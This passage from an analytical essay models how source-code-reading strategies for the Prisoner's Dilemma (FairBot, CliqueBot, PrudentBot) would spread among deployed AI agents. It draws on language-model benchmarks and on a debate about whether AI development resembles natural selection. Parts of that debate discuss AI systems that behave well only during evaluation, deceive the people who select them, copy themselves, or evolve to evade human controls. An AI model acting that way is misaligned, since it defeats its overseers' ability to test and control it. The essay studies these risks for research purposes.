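Even if the code is available and genuine, an agent built on a language model would probably read it as a programmer does, without looking for a formal proof, and it would sometimes be wrong. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how often language models make such errors with a test called SPARC. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from Axelrod, a public library of Python programs. The programs average 76 lines, and 85 of them make random choices. The model is given the code and must predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The correct answer comes from running the program.

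A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name, so each program has two altered versions. The masked version has no comments and meaningless class names. The obfuscated version also replaces all function and variable names with random strings.

| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| Kimi K2, told to reason first | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
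| Mistral Small, told to reason first | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The small drop from masked to obfuscated code suggests that the better models follow a program's logic and don't just recognise its name. The models did worse on programs that make random choices. The answer key may explain part of this, since such a program can behave differently from one run to the next.

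SPARC's question is easier than FairBot's because the test strategies react to past moves and don't read code, so the model never has to reason about a program that is reasoning about it. A correct "yes" also doesn't distinguish CooperateBot from a program that would retaliate. PrudentBot would also have to check how the program treats defectors.

These models are all from 2025 or earlier. The closest evidence on newer ones comes from *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), in which language models wrote complete strategies for two-player betting games. Other models then played against these strategies, sometimes with a description of the opponent's procedure. In five games where the best possible reply could be computed exactly, scores ran from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best. With the description, GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 (scores slightly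 above 1 are sampling error). Without it, they scored 0.81 and 0.71. The older Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way. Frontier models can evidently make almost full use of a strategy they are shown. But in these games one player's gain is the other's loss, so the results show skill at exploiting an opponent and don't test whether a model can recognise one that would cooperate.

A model may not read its opponent's code even when it can. *CodeClash* (2025) gave models a copy of their opponent's code between rounds of a programming contest. GPT-5 opened it in 12.8 per cent of rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 99.3 per cent, yet GPT-5 won more often. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's repeated games, the programs used the opponent's code most in the first round of submissions and much less afterwards, when the models could respond to what had already happened.

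Lin and colleagues propose building this kind of reading into how agents learn. Each agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, is written as ordinary source code instead of network weights. A language model reads the opponent's policy and writes a policy in response. The system runs this code, reports any errors and the payoffs to the model as text, and has it revise the code. Then the other agent takes its turn. With o4-mini, the method quickly found the best joint outcome in three simple coordination games, but its results were unstable in a game where two agents gather food on a grid. The agents had the same interests in all of these games, so neither had a reason to exploit the other.

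In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same procedure could easily end in defection, because the language model reads the opponent's code but writes a program that doesn't. The best reply to such a program is always to defect, so mutual cooperation requires programs that respond to the code they read.

### Watching instead of reading

An agent can still try to infer another agent's hidden code from its behaviour. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 75 hidden programs for five games. A model watched each program play, could write opponents to probe it, and then had to write a program that behaved the same way. Twelve models closed between 34 and 72 per cent of the gap between a simple starting program and the target's behaviour. Models that wrote strategies against a target won more often with reconstructed code than with none, and more often still with the true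 source code.

This needs a history of play, which a newly met agent may not have. The hidden programs also never changed or tried to conceal anything, but Rahmani and colleagues warn that real agents might do both. Finally, behaviour in some situations doesn't determine behaviour in others, so an agent could cooperate in every situation where others have observed it and defect in an important new one.

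### What reading errors do to the conclusions

Suppose a reader is an agent that cooperates if it judges that its opponent will cooperate. It is wrong about 12 per cent of opponents, roughly o4-mini's error rate on masked code, and its errors are random and independent. When two readers meet, both judge correctly with probability $0.88^2$, and the average payoff is

$$3(0.88)^2 + 5(0.12)(0.88) + 0(0.88)(0.12) + 1(0.12)^2 \approx 2.87.$$

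A DefectBot gets 5 from a reader that misjudges it and 1 otherwise, which comes to $5(0.12) + 1(0.88) = 1.48$. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| Payoff to the row program | Reader | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 2.87 | 3.24 | 0.88 |
| CooperateBot | 2.64 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1.48 | 5 | 1 |

A rare DefectBot earns far less than the readers around it, so conclusion 3 holds, and it would still hold at much higher error rates. If readers always recognise each other but accept a share $q$ of defectors, a DefectBot earns $1+4q$ and the readers earn 3, so conclusion 3 fails only when $q$ is above one half. If readers wrongly reject each other as often as they wrongly accept defectors, it fails when both error rates reach about 37 per cent. The conclusion also holds if the errors are correlated. Two readers built on the same model might misjudge each other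 at the same time, but they would still earn 2.76.

Misreading code weakens conclusion 1 more. A rare reader among DefectBots earns 0.88, while the DefectBots earn 1, because the reader sometimes cooperates with a DefectBot by mistake. Readers now gain only when they make up more than about 8 per cent of the population, or 12 per cent at o4-mini's error rate on obfuscated code.

The effect on conclusion 4 depends on how often readers misjudge CooperateBot. If they misjudge it as often as they misjudge other programs, CooperateBot no longer ties with readers. It earns less than they do, 2.64, so selection removes it before it can drift. But a program that consists of the single instruction "cooperate" is very easy to read. If readers misjudge it less than about 4.5 per cent of the time, CooperateBot earns more than they do and spreads without drift.

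We can't tell from SPARC which of these cases applies, because its published scores give only overall accuracy and don't show how many of o4-mini's errors came from mistaking defectors for cooperators.

The assumption that errors are random is more doubtful. A model that misreads a program once may well misread it every time. Suppose readers always accept 12 per cent of defecting programs and always reject the rest. The average defector still earns 1.48, but each accepted defector earns 5 from every reader, while readers earn at most 3 from each other. Conclusion 3 then fails as soon as one such program appears, even if nobody designed it to be misread. Someone who wants to mislead readers can write programs that exploit these errors, so the error rate on ordinary programs doesn't predict how often readers will accept such programs.

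## Deciding what is copied and who selects it

Payoffs, with or without reading errors, change the make-up of a population only if they affect how often people or programs copy each design. In the five-program model, an agent is just its program, so copying the program copies the whole agent. A deployed agent combines a model's weights, a system prompt and surrounding code, and different people may copy each part at different times.

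### Naming the population and the copied unit

Peter Godfrey-Smith points out in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that we can't talk about fitness or heritability without knowing which organism is the parent of which. If an agent runs on Claude, with a prompt adapted from a colleague's and a framework from a public repository, each part has a different parent. So before applying the replicator equation to agents, we have to specify which agents belong to the population, which part passes from one to another, who makes the copy, and whether that part contains the rule that reads an opponent's code.

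The way we count members can change which design looks successful. Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models for others to download. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found that the model with the most direct descendants on the site was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, while the most downloaded model was a detector of explicit pictures. Neither count is right for a game between agents, because the share $x_i$ in the equation is the probability that the next opponent carries design $i$. An agent should therefore count once for every game it plays.

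Neutral drift depends on how many parties choose designs independently, rather than on how many agents can meet. Suppose 1,000 agents belong to ten companies of equal size, and each company runs a single design and replaces it everywhere at once. An agent can still meet any of the other 999, but only ten companies choose the designs. If each of the 1,000 agents independently copied others at random, one CooperateBot among FairBots would have a 1 in 500 chance of drifting up to half the population. If the companies copy each other at random instead, a CooperateBot adopted by one company has a 1 in 5 chance of doing so. Conclusion 4, that drift can let DefectBot invade a population of FairBots, therefore matters more when a few companies choose the designs, however many agents they run.

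### Five things people can copy

Suppose Rose's company runs an agent that trades digital goods and uses FairBot to decide whether to keep its side of a swap. Bill's company wants to copy the agent, or part of it.

| What Bill copies | How faithful the copy is | Who can copy it | Whether FairBot comes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Exact, unless someone compresses them | The developer; for open-weight models, anyone | Only if training built the rule into the weights, and a prompt may override it |
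| Fine-tuned variant (a model that someone has trained further) | Inexact, because the extra training changes the weights | Developers who adapt other people's models | Perhaps, but Bill has to test for it |
| System prompt | Exact as text, though people often edit it | Anyone who can see it | The wording does, but the behaviour depends on the model |
| Surrounding code | Exact until someone edits it | Programmers and coding agents with access to it | Yes, if the code chooses the move |
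| A single decision rule | The text changes, but the behaviour may stay the same | Anyone who understands the rule and can rewrite it | Yes, because the rule is all that Bill takes |

Computers copy files so accurately that accidental errors matter little. Most differences between agents come from people who edit what they copy or combine it with something else. If Bill connects Rose's trading code to another model, he still has FairBot, provided that the code alone determines the move. But if he copies her prompt, which tells the model to cooperate only with cooperators, his model may apply the same words differently.

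For predictions about programs that read each other's source code, the useful unit is the smallest part of the agent that determines its move. If the agent's code calls FairBot directly, that part could be a few dozen lines. If the agent leaves the decision to a language model, the unit is the weights, prompt and code together, because changing any of them can change the move.

### Family trees of published models

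The best records of copying cover models, not complete agents. Laufer and colleagues collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked each one to the model or models its developer made it from. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, five are fine-tuned variants and 13 are quantizations, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own.

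Laufer and colleagues compared related models by their metadata, the published tags for things like task, language and licence. Models in the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. But siblings generally resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random mutation would not produce. Suppose a model has 100 traits, and each of its two children differs from it in 10 traits chosen at random. The children would then differ from each other in about 19 traits. If eight of the ten changes were the same in both children, they would differ from each other in only four. Developers who adapt the same model evidently tend to change it in similar ways.

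The changes are also frequent. About 15 per cent of fine-tuned models have a different licence from their parent, and 23 per cent have a different task. Laufer and colleagues listed the 20 most common licences in the order that made as many changes as possible go down the list. If changes were random, no order would fit much more than half of them, but the best one fitted 84 per cent. Licences mostly became less restrictive, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms. For tasks, the best order fitted 95 per cent.

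These figures come from labels and documentation, so they don't measure how often weights or behaviour change in the same direction. None of the labels describes how a model plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, and many of the models have probably never run in an agent that deals with other agents. The data show that models inherit traits, but the replicator model also assumes that changes are rare and blind, and neither is true of the traits that Laufer and colleagues measured.

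A parent's model card, the page that describes it, is also about twice as long on average as its child's, and about 30 per cent of derived models have cards with wording that indicates automatic generation. Anyone predicting a descendant's behaviour will often have less information than they would for the original.

### What counts as natural selection

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection, and the debate about AI starts from them. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote them in full. In short:

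1. Individuals in a population differ from each other.
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. These differences are heritable, so that offspring tend to resemble their parents in how well they do.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems meet all three conditions. There are many different systems, some spread more than others, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones. Hendrycks also predicted that this process would make AI systems selfish. His best argument is that companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, even if those agents deceive people or have weak moral constraints. People may make the choice, but a firm that refuses the more effective agent risks losing to one that accepts it.

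Even if Hendrycks is right about the three conditions, the replicator equation also requires a design's growth to depend on its payoff in the game. Lewontin's conditions require only that designs grow at different rates for some heritable reason. If cheap agents outsold expensive ones, agents could meet all three conditions even if their payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma had no effect on their designs' growth.

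Boudry and Friederich don't deny that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that the conditions are minimal. They use Godfrey-Smith's account, in which populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. One is how faithfully individuals reproduce. Another is whether success depends on an individual's own features or on its circumstances. For example, an agent that comes installed on every office computer may spread regardless of its design. A third is whether small changes in a design make small differences to its success. CliqueBot does badly on this because a single added comment breaks its cooperation.

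In their view, three features make AI development less Darwinian than biological evolution:

- Engineers can redesign a system from scratch, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small changes.
- Developers copy ideas sideways from unrelated systems, so lines of descent become tangled.
- People with some foresight choose which systems to keep.

Designed leaps conflict with the assumption that new designs arise blindly, but sideways copying is less of a problem than it seems. The players in Schlag's model, described earlier, copy strategies from unrelated people, and the replicator equation still describes them. The equation requires a copy to play the game as the original did, but it does not require each copy to have a single parent. The Hugging Face data also contain less sideways copying than one might expect, since merged models, which have two or more parents, are much rarer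 than other derived models. But those records would not show borrowed ideas or training methods.

Boudry and Friederich regard human choice as the most important of the three, and compare AI development to domestication. The usual test of domestication is who controls reproduction. Breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient by keeping aggressive animals from breeding, and this selective breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition need not make products dangerous either. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become safer because passengers and regulators demand it. They do not equate domesticated with safe, since some breeders want fighting dogs and an army might select the most lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human control.

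### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) draws a similar distinction. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment. Müller and Szathmáry, who are evolutionary biologists, and Steels, an AI researcher, published the paper in PNAS in April. It led to an exchange with Boudry, who responded first in an essay and then in a shorter PNAS commentary.

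One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* notes that such systems have produced parasites and arms races that nobody designed, though their makers kept them in closed environments.

The two sides disagree about how close current AI development is to this. Müller and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. They think such methods are gradually moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have descendants. He seems to be right about this case as far as game strategies are concerned. The tests reward fixing bugs and solving programming problems, so they favour or penalise cooperation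 with other agents only as a side effect.

Müller and colleagues also think that domestic animals are a misleading comparison, for reasons given in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Animal and plant breeders have selected for traits that don't weaken human control, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and escape control. Any imperfect attempt to stop AI systems from reproducing would then favour those that evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry answers that decades of selection for better chess programs haven't made them harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess, so it is a weak comparison for an agent with tools and a bank account.

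This part of the dispute is about who will control copying in future, and we can't infer from it which strategy will spread. A DefectBot needn't resist being switched off, and programs that cooperate with each other might well resist it. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. These results make an ecosystem scenario more plausible, but they don't show that self-copying greatly influences which agents people use today.

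#### Many breeders

Boudry quotes an objection from Müller and colleagues that the domestication argument assumes centralised control. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. The selection criteria can also change between developer and user. A developer might select for docility, a platform for engagement and an attacker for the ability to do damage. Boudry replies that domestication doesn't require central control, since medieval farmers had no central breeding programme either. Different preferences should produce different kinds of agents, just as they produced many breeds of dog.

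For the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, what each breeder measures matters more than whether selection is blind. Suppose a company tests its agents against each other and copies each design in proportion to its payoff. This is a breeder scenario because people control every copy, but each design's share of the population still follows the replicator equation exactly, so DefectBot will spread among CooperateBots just as it would in the wild.

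A company that owned all the agents could instead judge designs by the average payoff of the whole population. It would remove DefectBot, because the average is highest, at 3, when all agents cooperate. But if ten companies each judge only their own agents, a company that replaces its CooperateBots with DefectBots gets 5 instead of 3 from every outside CooperateBot, while the other companies bear most of the loss. Foresight doesn't remove this incentive, although a company that foresees others defecting can protect itself by using FairBot.

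Boudry's point about variety holds when breeders want different things. If they all want higher payoffs from the same game, they may well converge on the same strategy. Hendrycks's argument about competition is also strongest in this second case, because it doesn't require blind selection. But that doesn't mean defectors will win. Where agents can read each other's code, a cooperator that can't be exploited may be more effective than a defector.

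#### Judging designs by their behaviour

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour alone, and behavioural tests can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk but points out that breeders have always worked this way, selecting dogs for thousands of years with no knowledge of genetics.

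This is the point in the exchange most relevant to source-reading programs. A breeder who tests FairBots and CooperateBots only against each other sees a payoff of 3 in every game. The results give the breeder no reason to prefer FairBot, so the shares of the two can drift. If the breeder adds one DefectBot to the tests, FairBot earns 1 against it and CooperateBot earns 0. The breeder can therefore prevent the drift in conclusion 4 by rejecting any design that cooperates with DefectBot.

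But the test works only for the defectors it includes. The program that exploits the gap in PrudentBot's check defects against DefectBot's exact text and cooperates with everything else, so it would pass. It would then earn 0 against a DefectBot with an added comment. The dog breeder's record gives little reassurance here, because dog breeders don't face opponents who study their tests and look for a case the tests missed.

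Müller and colleagues worry about deception for a related reason: a system that behaves well only during tests misleads the people who select it. According to Boudry, language models appear to deceive because they learned from human writing, and they have no evolved interest in deceiving anyone. That may be true, but evaluators will still copy an agent that cooperates during evaluation and defects after release, whatever causes its behaviour.

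Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, consider the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators, and ask for measurable thresholds. They also propose assessing the agentic system around a model as well as the model itself. This makes sense for game strategies because the decision rule may be in the surrounding code or the prompt.

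### Selection on parts

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether whole AI systems are the right unit. His essay in AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame* argues that development selects parameters, architectures and training procedures by how well they perform a task. A developer can discard a system and keep the training method, whereas an organism has to survive to pass anything on. Unlike a series of births and deaths, training adjusts the weights step by step, so even a useless intermediate version contributes information to the next one.

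Drexler adds that teams share code and research, so a useful invention can move between unrelated systems, whereas birds could not pass wings to bats. A single product may also combine dozens of models that run briefly for one task, which makes it hard to identify a persistent individual. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) describes current language models as having "persistence without descent". Developers retrain them and keep the improvements, which is closer to Lamarckian inheritance of acquired traits than to Darwinian reproduction.

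Drexler mainly wants to show that AI systems have no built-in tendency to acquire a drive for survival. That conclusion doesn't affect the Prisoner's Dilemma, because none of the five programs has such a drive. But his point about parts is relevant, because a strategy can spread for reasons unrelated to its payoff.

Suppose a better model adds 4 points per game to an agent's value, and its developer ships it with CooperateBot. All the other agents use an older model and DefectBot. DefectBot's lead in the game is never more than 2 points, so the new package is always worth at least 2 points more per game and will spread. CooperateBot spreads with it, although it does worse in the game at every stage. If someone then puts DefectBot on the better model, that agent will have both advantages and will displace the CooperateBots.

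A prediction about strategies therefore depends on how easily people can change one part of an agent without changing the rest. If they can replace the decision rule alone, rules compete on their payoffs, and the results for the five programs may apply. If the rule is encoded in the model's weights, it will mostly spread or disappear with the model. Drexler's argument is compatible with selection between whole agents, because customers usually buy or reject a complete product even though its developers improved the parts separately.

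### Whole copies and partial copies

If Bill copies Rose's entire agent, including its weights, prompt and code, CliqueBot and FairBot both work as they do in the model, so the two copies cooperate.

Partial copying affects the two programs differently. Suppose CliqueBot compares complete designs. Bill's agent and Rose's will then defect against each other even if the only difference is that Bill put his company's name in the prompt. Fine-tuning always changes the weights, so a fine-tuned variant can never belong to its parent's clique.

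Selection can repair some of this damage, since edited copies earn less. Let $e$ be the share of agents that still carry the original CliqueBot, and let $\mu$ be the probability that someone edits a copy. Assume that every edit is different, so an edited agent matches nobody and earns 1. The originals earn $1+2e$, and the population average is $1+2e^2$. If each generation leaves copies in proportion to its payoffs, the next share of originals is

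$$e' = (1-\mu)\,\frac{e(1+2e)}{1+2e^2}.$$

If people edit 15 per cent of copies ($\mu = 0.15$), the original clique settles at 75 per cent of the population if it starts above 10 per cent, and dies out if it starts below. At 75 per cent, the average payoff is about 2.1 instead of 3. The 15 per cent rate is only an illustration, though licences on Hugging Face change about this often. If people edit more than $2-\sqrt{3}$ (about 27 per cent) of copies, no clique can last and the average payoff falls to 1. CliqueBot is a strict equilibrium in the original model, but that does little to guarantee that a clique will last when most people customise what they copy.

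FairBot avoids this loss as long as the edits don't change its decision rule and other FairBots can still prove what it will do. The average payoff then stays at 3 no matter how often people edit the rest of the agent.

If CliqueBot compared only the part of the code that contains the decision rule, Bill could change his prompt and model and remain in the clique, but he could also keep that part of the code, ignore its answer and always defect. The other members would see a match and cooperate, so his agent would earn 5 from each of them. A mutant can fake a secret handshake in the same way. To prevent this, CliqueBot would have to check that the matching code controls the move, which means examining behaviour, as FairBot does.

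FairBot also has limits. If Bill copies only a prompt that describes the rule in words, his agent's move depends on a language model. There will probably be no proof that the agent cooperates, so Rose's FairBot will defect even if the agent would have cooperated. The kind of informal reader discussed earlier might still recognise the agent as a cooperator, with some risk of error.

People can also copy only part of the rule. PrudentBot without its second test is FairBot, and FairBot without its test is CooperateBot. A programmer might drop a test because proof searches are slow, or because every available example passes it. If 1 per cent of FairBot copies lose the test in each generation and nobody restores it, half of a population of FairBots will become CooperateBots within 69 generations. DefectBot can invade once more than half have lost the test.

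This doesn't depend on chance, so a large population doesn't protect against it, although it does protect against neutral drift. A few DefectBots don't give enough protection either. If DefectBots make up a steady 1 per cent of the population, FairBots leave only about 0.3 per cent more copies per generation than CooperateBots, which is too little to offset a loss of 1 per cent.

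## Working out how adoption changes each design's share

Bill could copy Rose's agent at any time. Whether he does depends on what he knows about its payoffs and how he responds to them, as it does for anyone else who runs an agent. An update rule describes how a user or developer switches from one design to another. The rule determines the equation for the shares $x_i$, and only some rules lead to the replicator equation.

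### Deriving the replicator equation from imitation

Suppose every user occasionally reviews their choice of agent by picking another user at random and comparing payoffs. If the other user did better, the reviewer switches to that user's design with probability $s$ times the difference in payoffs. Payoffs run from 0 to 5, so $s$ can be at most 1/5.

A design's share grows by the users who join it and shrinks by those who leave. Write $[z]_+$ for $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Then, with one review per user as the unit of time,

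$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j x_j\, s\,x_i\,[f_i-f_j]_+ \;-\; x_i\sum_j s\,x_j\,[f_j-f_i]_+ .$$

For each pair of designs, the difference between the two brackets is simply $f_i - f_j$, so the whole expression reduces to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = s\,x_i\sum_j x_j (f_i-f_j) = s\,x_i\,(f_i-\bar f).$$

This is the replicator equation with a constant in front, although no agent has reproduced or died. Users don't need to know average payoffs and can compare results from a single game. Some will misjudge which design is better because of luck, but in a large population these errors cancel because the chance of switching is proportional to the gap between the results.

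The constant also gives the equation a time scale. With $s = 1/5$, one unit of replicator time is five reviews. DefectBot therefore takes about 12 reviews per user to grow from 1 per cent to half of a population of CooperateBots, and FairBot takes about 256 to do the same among DefectBots. If users review their agents monthly, DefectBot needs about one year and FairBot about 21 years, which is longer than most AI models are likely to stay in use.

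Schlag's *Why Imitate, and If So, How?* (1998) gives a reason for users to behave like this. Schlag looked for simple rules that raise a person's expected payoff whatever the odds for each option, and proportional imitation outperformed all the others. But he studied choices like picking from a row of slot machines, where payoffs are uncertain and one person's choice doesn't affect what another earns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's choice affects the other's payoff, so the same rule can lower everyone's payoff, as when DefectBots replace CooperateBots.

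Several other imitation rules also give the replicator equation. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) lists two. A user can copy a randomly chosen user with a probability that rises linearly with that user's payoff, or with a probability that falls linearly with their own. Under the second rule, users act on dissatisfaction with their own payoff and don't need to know anyone else's. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) uses a rule under which users sometimes copy lower earners. The probability of copying is one half when the two payoffs are equal and rises or falls with the gap between them. In a large population, this rule also gives the replicator equation, but shares change more slowly.

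### Other update rules

In all of these rules, a user considers a design with probability equal to its share, then responds in proportion to payoffs. Many real choices work differently. A user might consult a leaderboard, test every available product, or take whatever most people use.

The table applies six rules to two cases from the five-program model. In the first, FairBots start at 1 per cent among DefectBots. In the second, a few CooperateBots enter a population of FairBots, and both programs earn 3.

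| Update rule | Reviews per user before FairBots reach half | What happens to the CooperateBots |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a random user with probability proportional to the gap | 256 | Their share stays the same |
| Copy a random user with probability $1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$ | 103 | Their share drifts by chance |
| Pick a design at random from a list of the two, and switch with probability proportional to the gap | 23 | Their share stays the same |
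| Copy the design with the highest average payoff | 0.7 | Their share stays the same |
| Choose from a list of the two, with some noise | 0.7 | They rise to about half |
| Consider the majority choice of three random users | FairBots die out | They die out |

When FairBots make up 1 per cent of the population, they score only 0.02 points more than DefectBots. Under proportional imitation, hardly anyone switches because of a lead that small. If users instead copy the design at the top of a leaderboard, the same lead is enough to make every user who reviews their choice switch to FairBot.

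This assumes that the leaderboard shows averages. Suppose it shows the best single result instead, and a few DefectBots enter a population of 90 per cent FairBots and 10 per cent CooperateBots. A DefectBot earns about 1.4 on average, less than half of what the others earn, but it scores 5 against a CooperateBot, which no other design can match. Users who copy the top scorer will therefore copy DefectBot, although under the replicator equation it spreads only when CooperateBots make up more than 50 per cent of the population.

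Under **best response**, a more careful user would work out how every design, including those nobody uses yet, would do against the current population, and pick the best. Someone still has to write those unused designs, and the replicator model treats the creation of a new design as a rare accident. In the payoff table for the five programs, such a user has no reason to prefer DefectBot, because PrudentBot earns at least as much against every opponent and 2 points more against FairBots and PrudentBots.

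In a population of CooperateBots, DefectBot, CliqueBot and PrudentBot each earn 5, so a best responder might choose any of them. Once some users have chosen PrudentBot, it earns more than DefectBot. CooperateBots still disappear, but DefectBot doesn't necessarily replace them. Under the replicator equation, it does replace them when it is the only alternative present.

**Noisy choice.** Economists often assume that people usually choose the best option but sometimes choose a worse one, and do so less often the worse it is. In the logit rule, a reviewing user picks design $i$ with probability

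$$\frac{e^{f_i/\eta}}{\sum_k e^{f_k/\eta}},$$

where $\eta$ measures the noise. The table uses $\eta = 0.1$, at which users prefer a design that is 0.1 points better by about 2.7 to 1, and almost never choose one that is a whole point worse.

When two designs earn the same, the logit rule splits users evenly between them. An even split between FairBot and CooperateBot is the threshold at which DefectBot can invade. If we add DefectBot, still with $\eta = 0.1$, the population settles at about 56 per cent FairBots, 41 per cent CooperateBots and 3 per cent DefectBots. The average payoff is about 2.9, so the noise does little harm. With a few DefectBots present, FairBot earns slightly more than CooperateBot, which keeps CooperateBots below the threshold.

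**Following popularity.** For the last row, each user asks three others and considers the design that most of them use. The user then adopts it with probability $1/(1+e^{-\text{gap}})$, so payoffs still matter. But when DefectBots make up more than about 73 per cent of the population, so few users consider FairBot that it dies out despite its higher payoff. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* proves more generally that if users favour common designs and sometimes adopt a slightly worse one, the worse design can take over from any starting share above one half, provided that its disadvantage is small enough.

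The same paper describes a rule with the opposite bias. A user asks several others which designs they use, lists the designs mentioned, and picks one at random to consider, regardless of how many people mentioned it. A comparison website that gives each product one entry has a similar effect. If the user asks three people, the chance of considering a very rare design is about one and a half times its share. If users sometimes switch between designs that perform equally well, CooperateBots in a population of FairBots will grow towards half the population, even without random drift.

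### Comparing with opponents instead of other users

So far, users have compared themselves with people chosen from the whole population. If a user sees only the results of the agent that theirs has just played, the source-reading programs lose their advantage over DefectBot. A FairBot and a DefectBot both score 1 when they meet, and two FairBots both score 3. Neither user in these pairs sees the other doing better, so FairBots can't gain on DefectBots. DefectBot can still gain users from CooperateBot, because CooperateBot's users score 0 and see DefectBot score 5.

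Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found a similar effect with real language models. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, all of them may lose whatever they have kept. Huynh and colleagues tested five commercial models in groups made up of one or two of the models, measured their payoffs, and used the payoffs in a model of imitation.

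Within a group, agents that contribute less always end up with more, because all members share the same pool and risk. When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. At a 90 per cent risk of loss, the groups that imitation produced reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent when each group's model was chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, imitation instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, and this model almost always contributed exactly its fair share. The switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred at a population of only seven or eight agents.

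The size of a population and whom its users compare themselves with can therefore decide which design wins. Similarly, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that selecting systems during training for how they do relative to others may favour aggression or spite, since one agent's loss becomes another's gain.

### Strict equilibria, ties and dominated strategies

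A strict equilibrium is fairly safe from rare newcomers under most of these rules. In a population of CliqueBots, residents earn 3 and a newcomer earns 1. Under any standard form of imitation, designs with higher payoffs grow at higher rates, so a rare newcomer loses share. Users who choose the best response pick CliqueBot, since it is the only one. Small amounts of noise leave a few users with other designs. If users also favor popular designs, the residents are even safer.

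The exception occurs when the rule favours rare designs and users hardly respond to payoffs. If users ask three others, list the designs as above, and adopt one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\times\text{gap}})$, a newcomer can gain on CliqueBots when $\beta$ is below about 0.2, because its extra exposure then outweighs its 2-point disadvantage.

Ties carry no such protection, because when payoffs are equal the rest of the update rule decides what happens. The CooperateBots in the table stay where they are, drift, grow to half or die out, depending only on how users choose. This affects the five conclusions as follows:

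- Conclusion 1 (recognisers invade DefectBots) holds under most of the rules, though the time required varies from less than one review per user to hundreds. It fails if users follow the majority or compare themselves only with opponents.
- Conclusion 2 (CliqueBot keeps newcomers out, and the larger of two cliques wins) holds under every rule in the table, though noise leaves a few newcomers in place.
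- Conclusion 3 (DefectBot can't invade FairBots) also holds under every rule in the table. It fails if users see only their opponents' results, since DefectBots then don't lose users to FairBots.
- Conclusion 4 (CooperateBots drift in among FairBots) needs users who sometimes switch without a payoff reason. Under strictly proportional imitation, nobody would switch between the two programs, so there would be no drift at all.
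- Conclusion 5 (PrudentBot keeps CooperateBots out until chance removes it) becomes more secure under noisy choice. FairBot and PrudentBot tie, so about half of users keep choosing PrudentBot, and chance can't easily remove it.

Game theorists call a strategy strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more against every possible opponent. One might expect any sensible update rule to eliminate such strategies. The replicator equation does so if all strategies are present at the start, and so does exact best response. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that this is surprisingly fragile. They considered every rule with four properties:

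1. Small changes in payoffs or shares make only small changes in growth.
2. Designs with higher payoffs tend to grow.
3. Shares keep changing as long as some user could do better by switching.
4. Users take up an unused design if it would do best.

For all such rules, they constructed a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points.

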